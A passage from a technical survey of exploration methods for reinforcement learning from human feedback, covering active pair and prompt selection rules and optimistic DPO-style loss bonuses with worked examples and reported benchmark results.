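where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant.

The bonus measures how little the past comparisons have tested the way in which the two responses differ. For example, with two features, length and accuracy, and $\lambda = 1$, the learner might have labels for 99 pairs that differed by 1 in length and not at all in accuracy. The bonus is then 0.1 for another such pair and 1 for a pair that differs by 1 only in accuracy. The bonus is called elliptical because the weights that fit the labels form an ellipsoid, which is narrow in well-tested directions and long in the others.

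The bonus also limits how wrong the predicted reward gap can be. If $\hat\theta$ is the estimate of the weights, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\big|\langle \hat\theta - \theta^*, z \rangle\big| \;\le\; \|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_V \; b(z), \qquad \|v\|_V = \sqrt{v^\top V v}.$$

The first factor on the right is the same for every pair and, with high probability, roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. Pairs therefore differ only in $b(z)$. Two paraphrases have nearly the same features, so their bonus is close to zero, which avoids the problem with separate bounds.

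The formula for $V$ contains the past pairs but not their labels. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) refines it by weighting each past pair by the slope of the logistic function at its estimated reward gap. The slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.045 at a gap of 3. A comparison between evenly matched responses therefore counts more than five times as much as one with a gap of 3, whose result the learner could have largely predicted.

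For rewards that aren't linear, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, use a more general measure. It captures how much any two reward functions in the class under study can differ on the new pair, relative to how much they differ on past pairs. In the linear case, the elliptical bonus is an upper bound on this measure. In general, the learner has to solve a hard optimisation problem in every round, which they acknowledge may be impractical.

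With an ensemble, the standard deviation of the reward gap across members is a substitute that takes little compute. In the example, it is largest for B against D, at 2.7.

### Infomax

Infomax uses predicted preferences instead of rewards, and chooses the pair of responses for which those predictions vary most across the ensemble. Nothing in this rule favours good responses. SEA's rule for paid annotators uses the same variance, but only to choose the second response.

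In the example, infomax picks C against D, with a variance of 0.103. Members 1 and 3 give C a 95% chance of winning, while members 2 and 4 give it 31%. The runner-up is B against D, at 0.056. Dwaracherla and colleagues use the sample variance, which divides by 3 instead of 4. This raises the variance for C against D to 0.14 but keeps the pairs in the same order. No member ranks C or D first. Dwaracherla and colleagues see such choices as a possible limitation, since infomax may refine the estimated reward of a response that earlier labels have already shown to be poor.

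Whether the label for C against D is wasted depends on whether the members' predictions for that pair are related to which response they rank first, and infomax doesn't measure this. Suppose again that exactly one of the four members is right. Members 1 and 3, which predict that C will beat D, are also the two that rank B first. The result of C against D is then evidence about whether A or B is the best, and a guess after this label would be right 82% of the time, compared with 74% after B against D and 64% after A against B.

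If members 2 and 3 exchange their scores for D, all the averages and standard deviations stay the same, and infomax still picks C against D, with a variance of 0.11. But the members that predict a win for C are now 1 and 2, which rank different responses best. After the label, a guess at the best response would be right only 51% of the time. The label still provides information about D, which may improve the reward model in general, but it hardly helps find the best of these four responses.

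Melikidze and colleagues tested a rule they also call InfoMax, which maximises the width of the interval between $\underline{p}$ and $\overline{p}$. It also selects C against D here, with a width of 0.69. But the two rules differ sharply on the paraphrases with scores of +2, 0 and −2, where the variance is zero and the width is 0.93, close to the maximum. Poor results for the width rule are therefore weaker evidence against the variance rule than the shared name suggests.

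### Information-directed sampling weighs regret as well

The best rule in Asghari and colleagues' experiments is infomax, since it simply chooses the pair of responses with the largest variance in predicted preference, although they call it information-directed exploration and, in places, information-directed sampling.

The name comes from a different rule, which Russo and Van Roy (2014) proposed in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*. Their learner chooses so as to minimise

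$$\frac{(\text{expected regret})^2}{\text{information gained about which option is best}}.$$

The information gained is the mutual information between the identity of the best option and the next observation, which is how much the observation is expected to reduce uncertainty about which option is best. The rule makes a choice that is expected to perform poorly only if the observation would reduce this uncertainty a lot. Information that has no bearing on which option is best does not count.

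We can calculate both parts of the ratio for the original example, measuring information in bits. One bit would settle whether A or B is best.

| Pair | Variance of predicted preference | Expected regret | Information about the best response | Regret squared ÷ information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.022 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| A–C | 0.001 | 1.15 | 0.003 | about 400 |
| A–D | 0.020 | 1.70 | 0.14 | 20 |
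| B–C | 0.012 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 27 |
| B–D | 0.056 | 1.80 | 0.28 | 12 |
| C–D | 0.103 | 2.65 | 0.37 | 19 |

Russo and Van Roy's rule would send A and B. C against D gives about six times as much information, but its regret is nearly nine times as large, and the ratio squares the regret. (The full rule may also choose at random among several pairs, but here no mixture improves on A against B.)

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply information-directed sampling to preference labels in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*. Their algorithms maximise the sum of expected reward and an information term, so they too trade one against the other. Asghari and colleagues' rule has no term for reward or regret, which makes sense when labels come from paid annotators. Because the rule omits this, their results are evidence for infomax, and Russo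 and Van Roy's guarantees for information-directed sampling don't apply to it.

### Looking for a large gap in quality

Two rules from Melikidze and colleagues instead draw on the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the difference in quality between the two responses in a training pair matters more than how good either one is. A pair with a large gap gives training a clear direction even if the judge's verdict is easy to predict.

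Double reverse Thompson sampling draws two plausible reward functions and pairs the best response under one draw with the worst under the other. In the example, members 1 and 3 rank B best and D worst, while members 2 and 4 rank A best and C worst. If each draw picked a member at random, the rule would choose the pairs A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D equally often. It would never compare A with B, the pair that ordinary double Thompson sampling always chooses.

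The version that Melikidze and colleagues ran gives each response a score drawn uniformly between its lower and upper bounds, instead of drawing whole ensemble members. With $\beta = 1$ and independent draws, this sends A–D about half the time, B–D 28%, A–C 14% and B–C 8%. Their double Thompson sampling uses the same kind of draw, so it isn't quite the algorithm that Dwaracherla and colleagues tested. Drawing a separate score for each response discards the ensemble's information about which rewards rise and fall together.

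DeltaUCB makes no random draws. It sends the pair with the largest optimistic chance of a win, $\overline{p}(y \succ y')$. With $\beta = 1$, that pair is B and D, where B's optimistic chance of beating D is 99.6%. A against D comes second at 99.4%. DeltaUCB chooses B over A, even though B's average score is lower, because B's lead over D might be larger than A's. If $\beta$ were below about 0.35, it would send A and D instead.

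So DeltaUCB selects B–D because the gap in quality could be large, the standard deviation rule selects it because there is disagreement about that gap, and a ranking by upper bounds with $\beta = 2$ selects it because either response could be excellent. In Melikidze and colleagues' tests, models trained on pairs chosen by the gap-seeking rules did better than models trained on pairs from the researchers' versions of infomax and double Thompson sampling.

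### Deciding whether to ask

All the rules so far request a label for one pair of responses per prompt. The learner could save money by skipping this request when the reward model can already predict the label well enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) develops this idea first for linear rewards and then for DPO.

In the linear version, the learner draws one response at random as a baseline. It adds a multiple of the elliptical bonus to each candidate's estimated advantage over the baseline and takes the candidate with the highest total. If the bonus for this pair is at most a threshold $\Gamma$, the learner plays the pair without requesting a label. Otherwise it draws the first response again from its current policy, requests the label and updates.

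Skipping the label is safe because the learner does so only when its chosen response is already a best one. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest reward gap, over all prompts, between a best response and one that is not the best. An optimistic estimate exceeds the true advantage by at most twice the scaled bonus, and the threshold is low enough to keep this excess below $\Delta$. When the learner skips the label, its chosen response therefore falls short of the best by less than $\Delta$, so the shortfall must be zero.

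The number of labels is also limited, because the learner requests a label only in a poorly tested direction, and each label makes that direction better tested. Ji and colleagues prove that the total is of order $d^2/\Delta^2$, up to logarithmic factors, no matter how many prompts arrive. But the learner must know $\Delta$ in advance, and halving it quadruples the bound. With language models, the second-best response will nearly always be almost as good as the best, so $\Delta$ will be small and the bound too large to give much reassurance.

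The DPO version replaces the bonus with the gap in implicit reward between the two responses. If the gap is below 1.5, so that the model's predicted preference lies between 18% and 82%, the algorithm uses a real label. Otherwise, it trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label. This is a weaker test of ignorance than the elliptical bonus, because a single model's prediction can't separate ignorance from real disagreement among judges. A confident prediction could also be wrong, and training on it would reinforce the error.

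Ji and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 62,000 labelled pairs. Their method used 32,000 of the labels and averaged 59.01 on six benchmarks, compared with 58.66 for ordinary DPO with all 62,000. They report that this cut the number of labels by about half.

The selection rule probably explains little of the full method's advantage. Ordinary DPO had already reached 58.60 after 35,700 labels, so the second half of the data added almost nothing. When Ji and colleagues kept the rule but dropped the pseudo-labels, the average fell to between 58.44 and 58.50, even with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. The full method's advantage also comes from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, where it scored 3.6 points higher than DPO. Its average on the other five was about 0.3 points lower. With a stricter threshold and 16,000 labels, the overall average was 58.1, and the grade-school mathematics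 score was 20.4, compared with 29.7 under DPO.

### Choosing which prompts to ask about

A learner with a large pool of prompts can also choose which prompts to get labels for. Das and colleagues calculate the elliptical bonus for every prompt and response pair in the pool and send those with the highest values for labeling. In their practical version, the learner updates $V$ only after each batch, so one batch may contain many similar pairs.

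They also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their construction, all but one of $N$ prompts test the same feature, and the remaining prompt also depends on a second feature. With far fewer than $N$ labels, a random sample will probably miss that prompt, so the learner gets the weights wrong and chooses the worse response to it. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens at least 98% of the time. Their own algorithm's worst error over all prompts shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ labels. The failure of random sampling is narrow, because the learner still answers the other 9,999 prompts correctly, and the mistake would barely change an average over prompts.

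Das and colleagues report a large reduction in the preference data needed for a simple task, in which GPT-2 continues film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplies the preferences. A reward model trained on 5% of a pool of 5,000 pairs was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%, which is eight times as many pairs. A policy trained with 10% of the pool won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the random 40%. Positive sentiment is a much simpler preference than those chatbot developers care about, so the reduction may not carry over to chatbots.

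Their second test used dialogues and a 2-billion-parameter model. The win rate was again 60%, this time with equal numbers of labels. But they had built the training pool to show the value of careful selection. More than half of its pairs were near-ties, compared with 43% in the original dialogue data, which put random selection at a greater disadvantage.

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, choose prompts by a criterion closer to the final aim. They estimate each response's chance of beating a randomly drawn one and put upper and lower bounds on it. A prompt's priority is the highest upper bound among its responses minus the highest lower bound. For the prompt with the highest priority, the learner compares the response that has the highest upper bound against a random one.

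For the reward bounds in the example, with $\beta = 1$, this formula gives a priority of 2.51 − 1.86 = 0.65, which does not depend on D. If all the members agreed on the rewards of A and B, the priority would be zero despite their disagreement over D, whereas a rule based on the most uncertain pair would still rank the prompt highly.

Das and colleagues object to choosing the opponent at random, because a random response will nearly always lose, so the label will provide little information. For language models, Mehta and colleagues reduce this problem by sampling opponents from the model itself instead of from all possible texts. They estimate uncertainty by running the policy several times with dropout, which randomly switches off different parts of the network, and measuring how much its probabilities vary.

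They tested the method on three models and four datasets, with GPT-4o-mini supplying the labels. With a limited number of labels, they report improvements of over 13% compared with random selection. This figure compares performance at the same number of labels, so it doesn't translate directly into how many labels the method saves. The method was usually ahead later in training, but they describe the results as somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, because they could afford only a few runs of each experiment.

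## How can optimism be written into the training loss?

The rules described so far choose among responses the language model has already written, and most need an ensemble to measure uncertainty. In May 2024, three groups independently proposed changing the loss that trains the policy so that the policy would write more responses whose reward is still uncertain. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPO, *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SELM, and *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) introduced XPO. Each method adds one term to the DPO loss, and none needs an ensemble or a separate reward model.

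### Choosing the most hopeful reward function

Many reward functions usually fit the labels equally well, because they differ only on responses that no judge has compared. One might give all the untested responses mediocre rewards, while another gives one of them a very high reward. The ordinary training loss is the same for both. An optimistic learner chooses the second and trains a policy to write that response, so that a judge will see it.

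To put this into a formula, we need a number for how hopeful a reward function is. All three methods use the best value that any policy could reach under it, after the usual KL penalty:

$$J^*(r) = \max_{\pi}\; \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big\}.$$

Training then looks for the reward function that minimises

$$L(r) - \alpha J^*(r),$$

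where $L(r)$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, summed over the labelled pairs. The second term is the exploration bonus, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Mei and colleagues took the idea from reward-biased estimation, which dates back to work on adaptive control in 1982.

As it stands, this is impractical, because every step of reward training would require finding the best policy for the current reward. The equation used to derive DPO avoids that search. For the optimal policy $\pi_r$ and every response $y$, it reads

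$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\log Z(x).$$

The average of the left side over the responses of $\pi_r$ is the best value. The right side doesn't depend on $y$, so $J^*(r) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z(x)]$.

### Why the bonus does nothing by itself

The quantity $\beta\log Z(x)$ is an offset for each prompt, and preference labels depend only on differences in reward. A learner could therefore learn nothing and still increase the bonus without limit by adding the same amount to every reward.

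DPO has no separate offset to inflate, but the bonus is just as useless there. If we use the implicit reward $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ as the reward, then

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x) = 1,$$

and $\log Z(x)$ is zero whatever the policy.

Mei and colleagues solve this by fixing the offset. They choose a distribution over responses, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, called the calibration policy, and consider only reward functions whose average over its responses is zero. This rules out raising every reward at once, so a reward function can have a high maximum value only if some responses score much higher than the calibration responses do on average.

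The equation for $\beta\log Z(x)$ holds for every response, so we can average it over the calibration responses instead of those of $\pi_r$. The reward then averages to zero and drops out:

$$J^*(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The best value is now written entirely in terms of the policy. Subtracting $\alpha J^*(r)$ from the loss adds $\alpha\beta$ times the average log-probability of the calibration responses, plus a constant from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that training can ignore. The bonus therefore penalizes the policy for giving calibration responses high probability.

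Zhang and colleagues get the same result by a small change to the bonus. They measure each reward relative to that of a response from the reference model, which cancels the offset and amounts to calibrating on the reference model. XPO also uses reference responses. In round $t$ it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the response that the reference model wrote in round $i$, and the DPO loss is summed over all the labels so far instead of averaged. Xie and colleagues describe the new term as a one-line change to existing code.

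They justify it by splitting the policy's shortfall into two parts. If $J(\pi)$ is the true KL-penalised value of a policy and $\pi^*$ is the best policy, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi - \log\pi^*\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e],$$

where $e(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - r^*(x,y)$ is the error in the implicit reward. The penalty reduces the first part, which is large when the policy still gives reference responses more probability than the best policy would. The DPO loss reduces the second part by making the implicit reward gaps accurate.

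### Where the uncertainty has gone

Nothing in this loss measures uncertainty. It comes in through the balance between the two terms, as a small example shows. Suppose the reference model writes response A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Judges have compared A with B many times and split evenly, but they have never seen C. Let $\alpha = \beta = 1$, and calibrate on the reference model. Here are three policies that fit the labels equally well, since each writes A twice as often as B:

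| Share of A / B / C | Implied reward of C minus that of A | Best value $J^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 / 10 / 70 | +3.0 | 0.79 |
| 66 / 33 / 1 | −2.4 | 0.14 |

The second policy has the lowest total loss. It corresponds to a reward function in which C is much better than A, and no label contradicts that ranking. The policy writes C 70% of the time, so a judge will soon see C.

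Now suppose that judges had also compared C with A ten times and split evenly. The second policy implies that C would win 95% of those comparisons, so moving to it would raise the label loss by 8.8 and save only 0.79 through the bonus. The loss is now lowest if the policy stays at 60/30/10. The bonus thus changes the policy where there are no labels and has little effect where there are many. In their proofs, Mei and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both choose $\alpha$ so that the total bonus grows roughly with the square root of the number of labels. The label loss grows in proportion to that number, so it eventually outweighs the bonus.

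*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) describes this more formally. Minimising the VPO loss is like collecting all reward functions that fit the labels nearly as well as the best one, then choosing the most favourable of them. The collection acts as a confidence interval, and a larger $\alpha$ widens it. VPO changes which candidates the policy generates, but it doesn't estimate uncertainty for a particular pair, so it can't pick two responses out of 100 candidates as infomax can.

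The third row of the table shows a weakness of the penalty. The policy in that row nearly stops writing C, yet its loss is also lower than the reference model's, because the penalty falls whenever the policy departs from the reference model in any direction. If each response has its own adjustable score, the penalty raises the scores of responses that the policy writes more often than the reference model does and lowers the scores of those it writes less often. At the start, when the two models are identical, the penalty doesn't change the scores on average.

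So the penalty amplifies departures that have already begun, which may be in the wrong direction. Suppose A wins most of its comparisons with B. If DPO raises A's score by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.5, C's share falls from 10% to 7.9%, and the penalty then pushes it down further. A policy that favours C may still have the lowest loss, but small training steps won't necessarily reach it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus makes the loss non-convex even for simple policies, and their guarantee assumes that training finds the true minimum. In a real language model, responses share parameters, so the effect on an untested response is harder to predict.

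Reversing the sign of the bonus gives pessimism, which suits a fixed dataset because no new labels will correct an overestimate. VPO then rewards the policy for keeping the probability of the calibration responses high. Mei and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice science questions, where DPO's accuracy dropped significantly after 1,000 training steps but VPO's did not.

### Which responses the judge sees

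The three methods have nearly the same loss but form their pairs differently. VPO draws both responses from the current policy. XPO draws one from the current policy and one from the reference model. In practice, SELM has the model write one new response to each prompt and ranks it with the two already in the dataset. It then trains on the best and worst of the three, and the trained policy becomes the reference model for the next round.

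Li and Yan show that VPO's choice can defeat the purpose of the bonus. VPO is optimistic about how much better a response might be than the calibration responses, but the judge compares two new responses with each other. In a simplified version of their example, one response has reward 1 and is the only calibration response, and two others have reward 0. If the first comparison is between the two poor responses, the learner still doesn't know how either compares with the good one, so it optimistically assumes that both could be far better. It then writes almost nothing else, and the judge keeps comparing the same two poor responses.

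XPO addresses this directly by drawing the second response from the reference model. Xie and colleagues also warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference model produces good responses often enough.

### What the first experiments found

All three groups compared their method with iterative DPO, which trains in rounds on fresh responses but has no bonus. AI models supplied the labels. The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 results after three rounds of training. In this benchmark, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed comparison model. The win rates are corrected for answer length.

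| Method | Base model | Win rate with bonus | Win rate of iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | Zephyr-7B-SFT | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| SELM | Zephyr-7B-SFT | 24.3% | 22.2% |
| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.7% | 33.2% |
| XPO | Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | 29.4% | 27.3% |

The gains range from zero to about two percentage points. Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed can shift win rates on their chat benchmarks by three or four points, so a two-point gain in one comparison is weak evidence. XPO also gained 2.3 points on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. In the first round, it was slightly behind DPO on both benchmarks. SELM on Zephyr was level with DPO after one round and behind after two. A method that uses early labels for exploration could plausibly show such a delay, but noise could also produce it.

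VPO did better in other tests. On Zephyr it scored 7.61 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, against 7.46 for DPO. In a summarisation task with a small PaLM 2 model, its win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's during training but ended higher. The larger of two bonus strengths worked better. Mei and colleagues also ran a ten-option bandit problem 50 times. With a suitable $\alpha$, VPO had slightly more regret than a learner without the bonus in the first 100 rounds, but less in the long run.

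These experiments mostly compare quality at an equal number of labels, so they don't measure how many labels the bonus saves. Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring this. In direct comparisons, their Zephyr model beat an iterative DPO model trained on twice as much data. But DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval had risen by only 0.07 points between the second and third rounds, so extra data was barely helping it by then, and even a small gain in quality could look like a large saving in data.

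A cruder form of exploration is competitive with XPO. A published model from the same training pipeline used the best and worst of eight responses as its pairs. It scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval, above XPO's 29.4%, but 23.1 on Arena-Hard, below XPO's 27.2. XPO used a quarter as many generated responses.

### Is the bonus really optimistic?

Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that the bonus as usually stated fails to encourage exploration. They first prove the cancellation described above. Under the KL penalty used here, called reverse KL, training with the bonus $J^*(r)$ leads to the same policies as training without it.

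Their second result concerns other ways of measuring the distance from the reference model. Forward KL, for example, averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. With this penalty, the bonus becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is highest when the policy equals the reference model. In the example with three responses, it is 0 for the reference model and −0.79 for the policy that writes C 70% of the time. This is the same expression that VPO and XPO penalise, but now training rewards it. The bonus therefore pulls the policy back toward responses that were already common. The Hellinger distance, which lies between the two forms of KL, has the same problem.

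Li and colleagues grant that the losses the earlier groups actually used avoid this problem. SELM's bonus still has an effect because it subtracts the reward of a reference response, and XPO's does because it relies on an identity that holds for reverse KL. They accept that VPO's bonus has an effect too, but object that the VPO experiments used rejected responses in place of the calibration policy. This is a fair criticism of the link between theory and practice, because the calibration policy is supposed to be fixed and the rejected responses change as the policy does.

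The objection is weaker against the theory of VPO, which includes calibration from the start. Li and colleagues' proofs omit calibration. They also say that the earlier fixes don't extend beyond reverse KL, but calibrating on the reference model should help there too. With this calibration, a policy that stays at the reference model incurs no penalty and has an average reward of zero. The best value is therefore never negative, and it is positive only if some other policy has a higher average reward.

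### A more general bonus

Li and colleagues propose a test for optimism. A bonus passes if it pushes up the probability of a response more strongly when earlier policies rarely wrote that response. Since nobody can calculate how often all the earlier policies would have written a text, they use the reference model as a stand-in. They then construct a family of bonuses that pass, called the general exploratory bonus. Under reverse KL it takes a simple form:

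$$\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u(\pi(y\mid x))\big],$$

where $u$ is any suitable function that decreases as the policy's probability rises, and $\kappa$ sets the strength. Choosing $u = 1 - \log\pi$ gives the term in SELM and XPO. The new versions use $-\pi$, $1/\pi$ or $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$, up to a constant. They differ in how hard they push down responses that have already become rare. The push on the log-probability is constant with $-\log\pi$, weakens with $-\pi$ and strengthens with $1/\pi$.

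The test treats a response as uncertain if the reference model rarely writes it, regardless of how many labels cover similar responses. For example, the reference model rarely writes gibberish, but a few labels would be enough to show that gibberish is bad. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes DEPO, a method whose bonus does depend on past comparisons. It calculates an upper confidence bound from the features of the responses that judges have already compared, and encourages exploration in directions those comparisons cover poorly. This brings something close to the elliptical bonus into the training loss. DEPO improved on strong online baselines across several benchmarks.

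Li and colleagues compared their bonuses with the earlier ones over three rounds of training. They used two base models and a reward model as the judge, and measured how often the judge preferred a trained model's responses to those of its base model:

| Method | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (passive exploration) | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
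| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| New bonus, $-\pi$ | 81.0% | 74.3% |
| New bonus, $1/\pi$ | 80.0% | 74.8% |
| New bonus, arctanh | 79.7% | 75.0% |

VPO, SELM and XPO each beat DPO with one base model and lost to it with the other, never by more than 1.5 points. When Li and colleagues ran DPO and their own bonuses five times each, the standard deviation between runs was about one point. The single results for the earlier methods therefore don't clearly show that those bonuses help on this task.

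The new bonuses beat DPO, averaging 79.6% to 80.6% compared with 77.5% with Mistral, and 73.9% to 74.6% compared with 72.9% with Llama. Most of these gains are statistically significant, but they are small and come from the best of several bonus strengths. Li and colleagues also ran the uncorrected bonus under the Hellinger distance and forward KL. It did worse than ordinary training in three of four cases, by 1.2 to 3.6 points, which supports their objection.

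It is less clear that exploration explains the gains. The new bonuses apply only to rejected responses, because penalising preferred ones would work against the labels. This restriction raised the win rate by up to 1.2 points under reverse KL. But DPO already lowers the probability of rejected responses, so some of the benefit may come from lowering it further. The trained policies did write more responses that were improbable under the reference model, as intended, but the variety of their responses, measured by the share of distinct word sequences, hardly changed.

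The case for exploration is stronger when good responses are rare at the outset. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues started with 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. They trained on the remaining 12,000, pairing a correct answer with a wrong one. They then measured pass at 16, the share of test problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts. The average over three benchmarks was 56.9% with DPO and 62.8% with the best new bonus. On the olympiad problems alone, the scores were 57.8% and 65.8%.

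This gain is much larger than those on chat prompts, as we would expect if the bonus helps the model find answers it would otherwise miss. Pass at 16 also favours a model that varies its attempts. However, the labels came from a program that checks answers, so they cost almost nothing and had none of the noise in human preferences. The result therefore doesn't show that paid preference labels would give a similar gain.

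Li and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with a small simulation in which a learner had 1,000 options and the best one was very unlikely under the starting policy. After 5,000 rounds, the learner trained with DPO had settled on an inferior option because it had never tried the best one. Learners trained with each of the three new bonuses found the best option.

### A bonus based on winning instead of reward

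XPO's pairs become less useful as the policy improves, because the reference model stays the same. Li and Yan give an example in which the reference model nearly always writes a response with reward 0, while two better responses differ in reward by 2. If those two have rewards of 10 and 8, they beat the reference response 99.995% and 99.97% of the time. It would take thousands of labels to tell them apart by comparing each with the reference response. In a direct comparison, the better one would win 88% of the time.

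Li and Yan solve this by letting the comparison improve with the policy. They compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and calibrate the bonus on the latest policy. Wu and colleagues form pairs the same way but add an explicit uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward.

*Avoiding $\exp(R_{max})$ scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also changes the bonus. Its method, SE-POPO, replaces the best value with the estimated chance that the policy's response beats one from a comparison policy, called the sampler. This matters when reward gaps are large. Raising a response's reward lead over the sampler from 5 to 10 would add 5 to a bonus based on reward, but it raises the chance of winning only from 99.3% to nearly 100%. More optimism about a response that already wins therefore adds little to the bonus. The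 algorithm runs in stages, and the policy from each stage becomes the sampler for the next.

Calculating this bonus requires new responses from the policy at every training step, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. They dropped the part that depends on those responses and ran a simpler version:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\left[\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

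Training maximises this term, so it again lowers the probability of the sampler's responses. Unlike XPO's penalty, this term levels off as a response's implicit reward falls. The downward push on the response is proportional to the slope of the logistic function, so it is less than a fifth as strong at an implicit reward of −3 as at 0.

After three rounds with a Llama-3-8B model, SE-POPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 40.1%, compared with 38.2% for XPO and 36.1% for DPO. The bonus gained only about one point over DPO on held-out prompts with the same judge as in training, where the win rates were 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO. Chen and colleagues argue that tests with the same judge are more realistic, because in practice the people who supply the training labels also evaluate the result.

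Both bonuses also made answers about 4% longer than DPO's on AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, since a model can make the sampler's responses less probable by writing longer ones. Judges often favour longer answers, so part of any gain that isn't corrected for length may come from length rather than exploration.

They also tested the choice of second response separately, using DPO without any bonus. After two rounds, it made almost no difference whether both responses came from the current policy or one came from the initial model. After three rounds, the policy trained on its own pairs beat the initial model 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the policy trained on mixed pairs.

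## Is deliberate exploration provably needed?

On chat benchmarks, methods with exploration bonuses scored a point or two higher than DPO without a bonus, a gap that is hard to distinguish from noise. One group of proofs shows that, in some cases, a learner that only samples from its own policy must fail while one that explores deliberately succeeds. The simplest such case has two responses. A second group, mostly from 2025 and 2026, shows that a learner with a strong KL penalty does well without a bonus. The two groups are compatible because they concern different values of $\beta$.

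### A good response that the reference model rarely writes

Xie and colleagues analyse online DPO, which draws both responses in every pair from the current policy, on one prompt with two possible responses. They prove that for any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls short of the best policy by at least 1/8 in KL-penalised value. That is 6 rounds for $\beta = 0.05$, about 260 for $\beta = 0.02$ and about 134,000 for $\beta = 0.01$. These values are realistic, since Li and Yan note that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on preference labels, worked best with $\beta$ around 0.01 to 0.02, although $\beta$ only has meaning relative to the scale of the rewards.

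For example, suppose the better of two responses has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, $\beta = 0.02$, and the reference model writes the better one with probability 1/518. A policy that always wrote the better response would incur a KL penalty of only $0.02 \times \ln 518$, or 0.125, so the best policy writes it almost every time. But online DPO starts from the reference model, so nearly every pair contains the poor response twice. Two identical responses have the same implicit reward under every policy, so labeling such a pair has no effect on training. After 259 rounds, or 518 draws, there is still a 37% chance that the better response has never come up.

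The same thing happens to offline and iterative DPO, so collecting labels online is no help here.

Passive exploration can do much worse than in this example. If the reference model generated the better response once in 72 billion attempts, the KL penalty for always generating it would be 0.5. That is less than the reward of 1, so the best policy would generate it nearly every time, but passive exploration would practically never find it.

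The proof assumes that the learner draws only two responses per label. A learner that generates 100 candidates per prompt would produce the one-in-518 response within about five rounds on average. With $\beta = 0.01$ and a response that appears once in 268,000 attempts, it would take about 2,700 rounds. The selection rule would then have to send that response to the judge. The learner can therefore overcome part of the difficulty by using more computing time instead of more labels, unless the response is extremely rare.

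### What XPO guarantees

XPO adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of the reference model's responses, so in this example it soon moves toward the untested one. Xie and colleagues prove that after $T$ labels, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the best policy $\hat\pi$ among those XPO has produced satisfies

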